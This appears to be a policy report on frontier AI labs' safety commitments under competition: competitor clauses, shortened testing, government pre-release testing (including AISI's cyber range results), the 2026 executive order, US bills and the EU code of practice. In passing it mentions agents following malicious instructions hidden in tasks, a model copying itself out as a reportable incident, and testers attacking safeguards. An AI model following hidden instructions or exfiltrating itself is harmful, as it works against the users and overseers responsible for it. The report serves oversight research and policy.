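| September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models' capabilities | Not at all, except in an extreme emergency |
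| May 2025 | If it lacks the security required to train a more capable model | It may lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without them |
| July 2026 | In two situations that depend on its competitors | It makes no promise to pause if a close rival is careless |

In its original policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. To avoid a "race to the bottom", a footnote ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. The policy allowed an exception for emergencies, such as a rogue state whose reckless development was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after Anthropic had consulted governments.

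A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. This exception was in some ways looser than OpenAI's, because a rival could trigger it before releasing anything, and Anthropic didn't promise to remain safer than that rival.

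In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general commitment to pause. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either.
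- Governments had moved slowly, and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety.
- A single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later models would need. The research organisation RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also cited competition as a reason for changing its policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also says that this has not yet happened, so Anthropic changed its policy in anticipation of reckless rivals.

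In the July version, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only for models it calls highly capable. These are models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own don't yet match theirs.

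Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor. This may well be the usual situation, since Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its promises don't cover. In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. If Anthropic justifies going ahead by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway, it must publish an analysis of those competitors. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the decision must be approved by its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the company's management.

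### Does competition shorten testing?

The most serious accusation rests largely on anonymous accounts. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time for new models from months to days, for both its staff and outside testers, and that people familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for about six months, and one tester said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it still tested properly for catastrophic risks.

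Part of this is on the record. In the framework it published days later, OpenAI said it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It was relying more on automated tests to speed up product development but hadn't abandoned human-led testing, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also said publicly that it had had relatively little time with OpenAI's o3 model that month. OpenAI's move to faster testing is therefore well documented, but the claim that its testing became less thorough depends much more on anonymous sources.

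Late safety reports are easier to establish because the dates are public. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. The company said the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its report in August, although an adviser had said at launch that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. A late report is a failure of transparency, since outsiders can't examine the evidence when it matters most. But it doesn't show that the company skipped tests or that a rival's schedule caused the delay.

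Anthropic has admitted on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) that in its first year under the policy, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and one round of testing finished three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models help people do dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that Anthropic has more powerful models by the time they finish. If labs release new models every few months, a nine-month study will always describe an old one, even if nobody cuts testing short.

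### The argument over competitor clauses

The most detailed defence of Anthropic's change is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the employee who led the rewrite. It argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, and that a pause wouldn't necessarily alarm governments. This is because a company can lose confidence that its model is safe long before it can prove that the model is dangerous, and stopping during that period would look like raising a false alarm.

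The essay also describes a cost of strict promises that people outside the labs seldom mention. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down alone if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. The employee felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. They don't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but their first-hand account suggests that a promise nobody expects to keep can make safety assessments less honest.

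The obvious objection is that each company's use of its exception gives the next company a reason to use its own. Suppose a rival's reckless release raises the chance of a catastrophe to 10%, and four other labs then relax their safeguards, each adding one percentage point. Each can truthfully say it added little, but together they raise the risk to 14%. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can relax its safeguards. But if every lab followed that rule, they could all end up only slightly safer than the least careful one.

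How much a lab adds to the risk a rival has already created depends on the kind of harm. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so a second such model may add little danger. With loss of control, each system adds its own risk. If two AI systems each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%. The second system adds 4.75 percentage points, almost as much as the 5 it would add alone. A rival's recklessness is therefore a reasonable excuse for relaxing some safeguards but a very poor one for relaxing others, and OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's 2025 footnote don't make this distinction.

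A lone cautious firm may still reduce risk. In Gan's model of three racing labs, one lab's restraint achieved 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but defenders of competitor clauses often write as if one firm's restraint had no effect.

Labs can't see each other's safeguards very well. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough to tell which of its competitor scenarios applies. A company that wants to go faster can then assume the worst about its rivals. Outside evaluators working in several labs could make that harder, and could also give Anthropic the evidence required to trigger its promise to match careful competitors.

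Even a company with no competitor clause can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, as Anthropic did. According to the essay, openly revising a promise in advance is better than abandoning it when it becomes inconvenient. That seems right, but an explicit exception like OpenAI's at least obliges the company to announce that it is using the exception.

### What a legal minimum would change

If the law required every developer selling models in a country to block help with biological weapons, no company could use a rival's release as a reason to drop that safeguard. Companies would also have less reason to expect a domestic rival to release a model without it, since doing so would be illegal. They could still relax any promises that went beyond the legal minimum. A foreign lab could also publish an open-weight model without the safeguard, and domestic labs would still have to keep theirs.

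A duty to publish a framework does much less, because publication lets outsiders see a competitor clause but doesn't stop a company from using it. California, New York and the EU already have laws requiring publication, and company frameworks helped to shape them, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out. OpenAI now publishes a separate document on its legal duties in California and the EU, and keeps its voluntary framework for practices that go further.

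Legislators would also have to decide what happens when tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's biology tests were. Anthropic recommends that developers be required to make a strong argument that their models are safe, and that third parties judge whether it is good enough. Labs would still have an incentive to produce reassuring evidence, but they wouldn't be judging it themselves, and a lab with a bad result would no longer have to stop while less careful rivals went ahead. CSET suggests a milder step, in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would advise companies on what to do when competitors release models that cross a risk threshold.

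What companies do voluntarily also affects which laws are possible. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safeguard is feasible without slowing the industry down, and are much more willing to require what developers already do. If so, a safeguard that developers drop because of a rival will be harder to write into law later.

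## Government testing of AI models before release

A company that applies its own safety framework judges its own test results, and government testers can provide a second opinion. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The United States founded a similar institute in 2023 inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Both rely on companies to share their models voluntarily, and neither can block a release.

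### What the testers do

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Its British counterpart, AISI, has had similar access, and in late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested models from both companies.

Testers often get versions of a model that customers don't. A model with safeguards refuses many dangerous requests, which hides what it can do. A lab may therefore give testers a version without safeguards so they can measure its abilities, and let them attack the safeguards separately. The first test shows how much damage someone could do with a stolen model, and the second shows how hard it is to get the same help from the public version.

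Some tests need information that only governments have. CAISI works with national laboratories that use classified data to assess whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons, according to CSET. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. A private auditor would struggle to run such tests because it would need the classified data and staff cleared to see it.

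The company whose model is tested usually gets the results first. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A rival with a similar product might have wanted the same warning, but a private report to OpenAI wouldn't reach it, so testing amounts to cooperation between labs only if someone shares the results with them.

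### AISI's test of two OpenAI models

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. Designers plant weaknesses in most such tests. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes a range without planted weaknesses, called Zero Energy, where a model has to find its own way in. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows good security practices. AISI spent five months building it with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

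GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 attempts it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing.

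GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on the range, which is enough to show that this wasn't luck. If its true success rate were below 78%, the chance of 12 straight successes would be less than 5%. But the conditions favoured the model, because OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. The results are therefore strong evidence of what a stolen copy could do, but much weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with an ordinary account.

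AISI had expected the range to remain a useful test for some time. Earlier in 2026, it had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and about 20 hours for human professionals. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Within the year, models had gone from sometimes beating a weakly defended network to reliably beating a hardened one. A law that named particular tests would quickly go out of date, so any legal requirement would have to let a testing body replace the tests.

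The result fits OpenAI's decision in September to classify GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so the company doesn't seem to have understated the danger. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra almost three months before AISI published the result. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. That advice is useful, but it would have helped defenders more in September.

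### The executive order of June 2026

The American government had meanwhile designed a new system of review. President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026, but he cancelled the signing when technology leaders had already assembled at the White House (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*). PBS quotes him as saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China and everyone else. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

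Trump signed a revised executive order on AI on 2 June. It gave the government 30 days of early access to new models, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

News reports often described this as 30 days before a model's release. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is more particular. It sets out a voluntary process with four steps:

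1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
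4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

The 30-day period ends when a model is first released to selected partners, and the order sets no date for public release. It also states that this section of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The order's review covers only hacking, although safety researchers also worry about other dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control. The order puts intelligence and security agencies in charge and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role.

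A separate part of the order promotes safety cooperation more directly, through information sharing, which is the easiest kind. It created a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the testing framework, but officials gave no immediate details about what the tests would measure or how the results would be reported (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed and edited a draft, according to Fortune (2026). On 4 August, five Democratic senators complained in a letter about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The framework was still secret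 on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and a hostile state could learn what the NSA worries about. The reasons for keeping the procedure secret are less clear. A lab deciding whether to submit a model would like to know how its rivals are being treated, as would a foreign government deciding whether to rely on the results.

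### Whether voluntary review becomes a licence

Companies had reason to like a voluntary system because it could start within months and they could help design it. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called the order "an important step forward", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*.

Lawyers were more wary of the framework, which Ropes & Gray (2026) described as voluntary but with "mandatory implications". Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that the classified threshold gives the government some room to widen or narrow its review without telling anyone. Steptoe noted that taking part comes with incentives. The government buys AI, controls exports and helps choose the first customers, so it has many ways to disadvantage companies that refuse, even though taking part is voluntary.

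Events over the following months partly confirmed this fear. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

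In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official explained that the United States should secure its own systems first, and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and limited it to American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that the company hadn't submitted a model to the institute.

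On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction and that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days earlier, the president's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

Several of these accounts rely on anonymous officials, but Anthropic confirmed in its announcement that it was coordinating wider access to Mythos 5.1 with the US government. So for at least part of 2026, the system worked somewhat like a licence for early access, although the order explicitly rules one out.

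The episode also damaged safety cooperation between close allies, at least for a few weeks. American officials wanted to see the models first, though no law required it, and AISI had no right to them because its access depended on the companies' goodwill. A statute could have protected AISI's access or made the American-first policy permanent. Either way, companies and allies could have argued about its text, whereas no one can object to a private request until it leaks.

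Supporters of a stronger system complain instead that developers can decline testing, and that outsiders can't check what happened in the tests developers agree to. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't accept AI outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence.

Trump's worry about the American lead applies only weakly to this kind of review. A lab can keep training its next model while the NSA tests the current one, so it may lose a month of business without losing much of its lead. Delaying a release might even slow foreign followers, some of whom rely on distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

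### The bills in Congress

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed making this testing compulsory. His Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing of the most advanced models before deployment, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists a fine of at least $100,000 for each day a model stays available in violation of this rule.

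That minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, which wouldn't deter a company with billions in revenue from a release it considered valuable. Developers worry more about the weights. An outside tester can do more with a full copy of a model, but each additional copy is another that spies might steal.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. The bill would have made safety reviews mandatory. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz had shown his general attitude in May 2025, when he told a hearing that "standards is a code word for regulation" (Axios, 2025).

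One objection is weak evidence of how the whole Senate would vote. The separate talks between the parties are better evidence of the bill's difficulties. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By 29 September those talks had stalled too, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Congress then left Washington, and Warner expected it to stay away until after the November elections.

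### Amodei's aviation model

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more complete system on 10 June, eight days after Trump signed the order. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which can kill many people if they are badly designed or operated. The Federal Aviation Administration requires aircraft to pass technical tests, and Amodei wants a similar regime for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

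He had previously supported only transparency laws, because he thought regulators in 2023 and 2024 would have had to guess what form the dangers would take, and might have required useless tests while missing the real risks. He thinks the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview ended that uncertainty in cybersecurity, and that biological risks may follow soon.

His proposal differs from the executive order and the two bills mainly in who does the testing and what happens after a bad result.

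| | Which models | Who tests | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | Models above a secret threshold of hacking ability, if the developer agrees | NSA and other agencies | Help choose early users |
| Amodei's proposal, June | Models above a computing threshold | A government agency or approved private testers | Block or reverse a release |
| Warner's bill, July | Models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health | NSA | Fine developers that don't hand over the model |
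| Bipartisan House draft | Frontier developers' models | Auditors licensed by CAISI | Fine developers $1 million per violation |

The July bill's definition comes from its text, published by Senator Warner's office. The House terms come from the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The House draft would also write CAISI into law, so that a future commerce secretary couldn't simply abolish it. Some in the industry object that its audits and data-sharing duties are too aggressive.

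In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Axios called Amodei's ideas far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. One such critic is Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, who argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies, not ten-person start-ups, could afford independent testing and complicated compliance. He compares the proposal to letting makers of new drugs design the approval process for cheap generic copies. He also thinks a government power to block releases would push small firms that depend on open models into buying access from companies like Anthropic.

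Basing the threshold on computing power, as Amodei does, weakens the argument about start-ups. Suppose testing costs $5 million and the threshold covers only training runs that cost $500 million or more. Testing would then add at most 1% to the cost of training, so any company that could afford to train the model could also afford the test. The argument gets much stronger if the threshold is low, if it doesn't rise as computing gets cheaper, or if it covers a small firm that modifies someone else's large model. Warner's July definition has that last problem, since it also covers models that someone could modify to make them dangerous.

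Miller's argument about open-weight models is stronger. A developer can withdraw a faulty model that runs on its own computers, but not weights that people have already downloaded. A regulator would therefore have to be surer that a model is safe before allowing an open release, which would favour companies like Anthropic that keep their weights private. This doesn't show that the stricter treatment is wrong, because an open release can't be undone.

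To reduce the danger of abuse, Amodei would limit the power to block models to four areas of risk, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, and add protections against political favouritism. The events of summer 2026 suggest that officials who lack formal power over releases will use informal power instead, so opponents of a licence can't assume that rejecting one would leave releases free of government control.

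### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments have also tried testing models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In a first trial, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages.

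The second exercise tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards, and both AI systems and people judged the answers (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). The strength of safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and the AI judges were more reliable in some languages than in others. A lab that tests its safeguards only in English can therefore miss failures that a foreign institute would notice.

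A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in ranking the models. Testing methods matter because countries can't enforce a common limit on dangerous abilities until they can measure those abilities in the same way.

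Neither report lists the United States among the participants in the second and third exercises, although most frontier developers are American. The network's purpose was also changing. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as the British and American institutes had already done. Britain presented its name change as a focus on crime and national security. The Trump administration told CAISI, the American institute, to assess foreign AI systems and to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, so CAISI partly represents one of the competitors.

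China isn't a member of the network. In February 2025 several Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as a counterpart to the other countries' institutes. It coordinates existing organisations rather than operating as a single government laboratory like AISI. The network could still invite the association to take part in something like the language exercise, which used open-weight models and didn't require anyone to reveal secrets.

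Testers can also examine Chinese open-weight models without China's cooperation. After testing DeepSeek's models, CAISI reported in September 2025 that agents built on one of them were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The finding is useful to anyone who runs the model. But the Commerce Department promoted it partly as a reason to buy American, which probably made it less persuasive in Beijing. A joint test with a neutral third country would have been easier for DeepSeek to take seriously.

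### When the tester is also a customer

The United States government both tests and buys AI, and in 2026 these roles conflicted. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets it exclude the company from defence contracts.

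Anthropic challenged the decision, and two courts ruled differently. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

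The dispute was over a contract, not a safety test, and there is no public evidence that anyone used test results against Anthropic. But the NSA belongs to the department that made the designation, and the NSA's director decides which models the executive order covers. Other labs will have noticed that Anthropic was designated after it insisted on limits, and a lab negotiating with the Pentagon might reasonably hesitate to show the NSA an unfinished model with its safeguards removed.

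A separate testing agency would reduce the problem. Bank supervisors don't usually borrow from the banks they inspect, and CAISI, in the Commerce Department, is further from military buyers than the NSA. But CAISI doesn't have the NSA's knowledge of hacking, so it would still need the NSA's help. The law would also have to keep test results from the officials who negotiate contracts.

The appeals court's reasoning also creates a problem for safety rules. The Pentagon worried that a developer able to change or shut off its model after selling it might disrupt a military operation. A regulator would rely on the same control to reverse a dangerous release, as Amodei proposes. If military customers insist on models that the developer can't change or shut off, the government will need another way to withdraw them when testers find a problem.

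## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union can demand access to a model by law, whereas American and British testers depend on companies' goodwill. As Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters, so it binds rivals from several countries.

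### What the Act requires

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely through products built on those models. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

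The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, it must wait until August 2027. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and take a model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €600 million. Refusing to answer a request for information is itself an offence.

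### Which developers the threshold covers

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Taylor Wessing, a law firm, notes that a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose this risk, and that the Commission can change the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as those above it.

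The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the covered models. In July 2025, the experts who drafted the code's safety chapter gave three examples: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) adds Meta's Llama. xAI probably has a covered model too, since it signed the chapter written for such models. In that case, all five main American developers have covered models. The experts assumed that the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

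It is harder to tell whether Chinese developers' models reach the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training data. DeepSeek said that its V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, yet V3 competed with far more expensive American models. Newer Chinese models have probably used more, but an efficient developer can get close to the frontier without triggering the presumption.

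The threshold may also cover too many companies. The drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years, most of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

### A code written with the companies

Article 55 doesn't specify how to test a model or how much security is enough. A code of practice published on 10 July 2025 provides this detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, including model developers, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and the researcher Matthias Samwald chaired the work on safety and security.

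Rival companies commented on the same drafts of a rule that would bind them all, much as chemical companies had helped to design inspections of their own plants. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has 10. The drafters may have merged some commitments, so the lower number does not by itself show that the companies persuaded the experts to require less.

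The drafters could also build on existing practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code's third draft, measure by measure, with what leading companies already did or had promised. The code partly turns the companies' own safety frameworks into a common standard.

The final text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that signs it has to do the following for each new model:

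1. Write a safety framework that defines levels of risk in advance, mostly by what a model can do.
2. Assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups of people.
3. Test the model, normally with independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff. The chapter treats 20 business days as adequate time for most tests.
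4. Go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error.
5. Explain that judgement to the AI Office in a report, normally by the time the model goes on sale.

The 20 days would matter if OpenAI cut its testing from months to days, as the anonymous accounts alleged in 2025. At a minimum, companies' security must be able to resist about ten professional hackers with several months and a budget of €1 million. Companies must also plan for any other attackers they expect, but the chapter doesn't explicitly require protection against the best state hackers, which RAND had said was impossible at present.

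Deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm, and run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

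The chapter states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make staff a little less afraid to investigate, though a report could still lead the AI Office to ask awkward questions.

The chapter's main weakness is that each company still defines acceptable risk for itself. The company must justify its definition to a regulator, which the Seoul commitments did not require, but two rivals can set quite different standards and both comply.

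### Whether a rival's model can lower the standard

Nothing in the chapter lets a company drop a safeguard because a rival has released a comparable model without one. The test is whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. A company might argue that its model adds little risk if a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help. The text doesn't clearly rule this out, but the company would have to make the argument to the AI Office.

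Other developers' models matter in two places. One is the security commitment, which a company doesn't have to meet for a model that is less capable than some open-weight model. This is sensible as far as theft goes, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can download. It also means that one open release, perhaps by a Chinese lab that hasn't signed the code, can end the commitment for every weaker model.

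Companies can also skip some work, such as outside evaluation, if a model is similar to one that has already been judged safe. The comparison model could be a competitor's, but only if the company knows nearly everything about it, including its weights, so it will nearly always be one of the company's own older models or an open-weight one.

Rivals can also raise the standard. Companies must use "state of the art" methods, which the chapter defines as going beyond the best practice accepted among developers. If one lab finds a better way to test for biological risk and the others adopt it, a signatory that keeps using the old test may no longer comply. OpenAI's clause has the opposite effect, because it lets everyone else do less when one rival is careless.

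### Who signed

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that refuse still have to prove in some other way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission promises to concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, which gives them more predictability and less paperwork. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

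*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists twenty-one companies that had signed the code in full, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Google signed but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that this part promotes AI safety but that the rest was "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an overreach, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu aren't on the list either.

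Four of the five main American labs accepted the same safety standard within weeks of its publication. One of the four signed selectively, but it objected to copyright and other rules, not to safety. The threat of enforcement probably helped, and so did the drafting process. A lab that had commented on several drafts knew what it was agreeing to and that its competitors had seen the same text.

### Cooperation under the code

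Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, and most of them have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. It is meant to help companies interpret the code in the same way. This is fairly strong cooperation on common standards, but the taskforce isn't a channel for urgent warnings. The AI Office's involvement should reassure companies worried about competition law.

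The chapter lets labs warn each other indirectly, through the AI Office. Labs send the Office incident reports in confidence, and must take into account any relevant risk information it sends them. If OpenAI reported a failed safeguard, the Office could warn Anthropic and Google without revealing OpenAI's secrets, and they would have to consider the warning when assessing their own models. A serious incident involving a similar model can also require a lab to review its framework. The chapter encourages but doesn't require labs to share testing methods and equipment.

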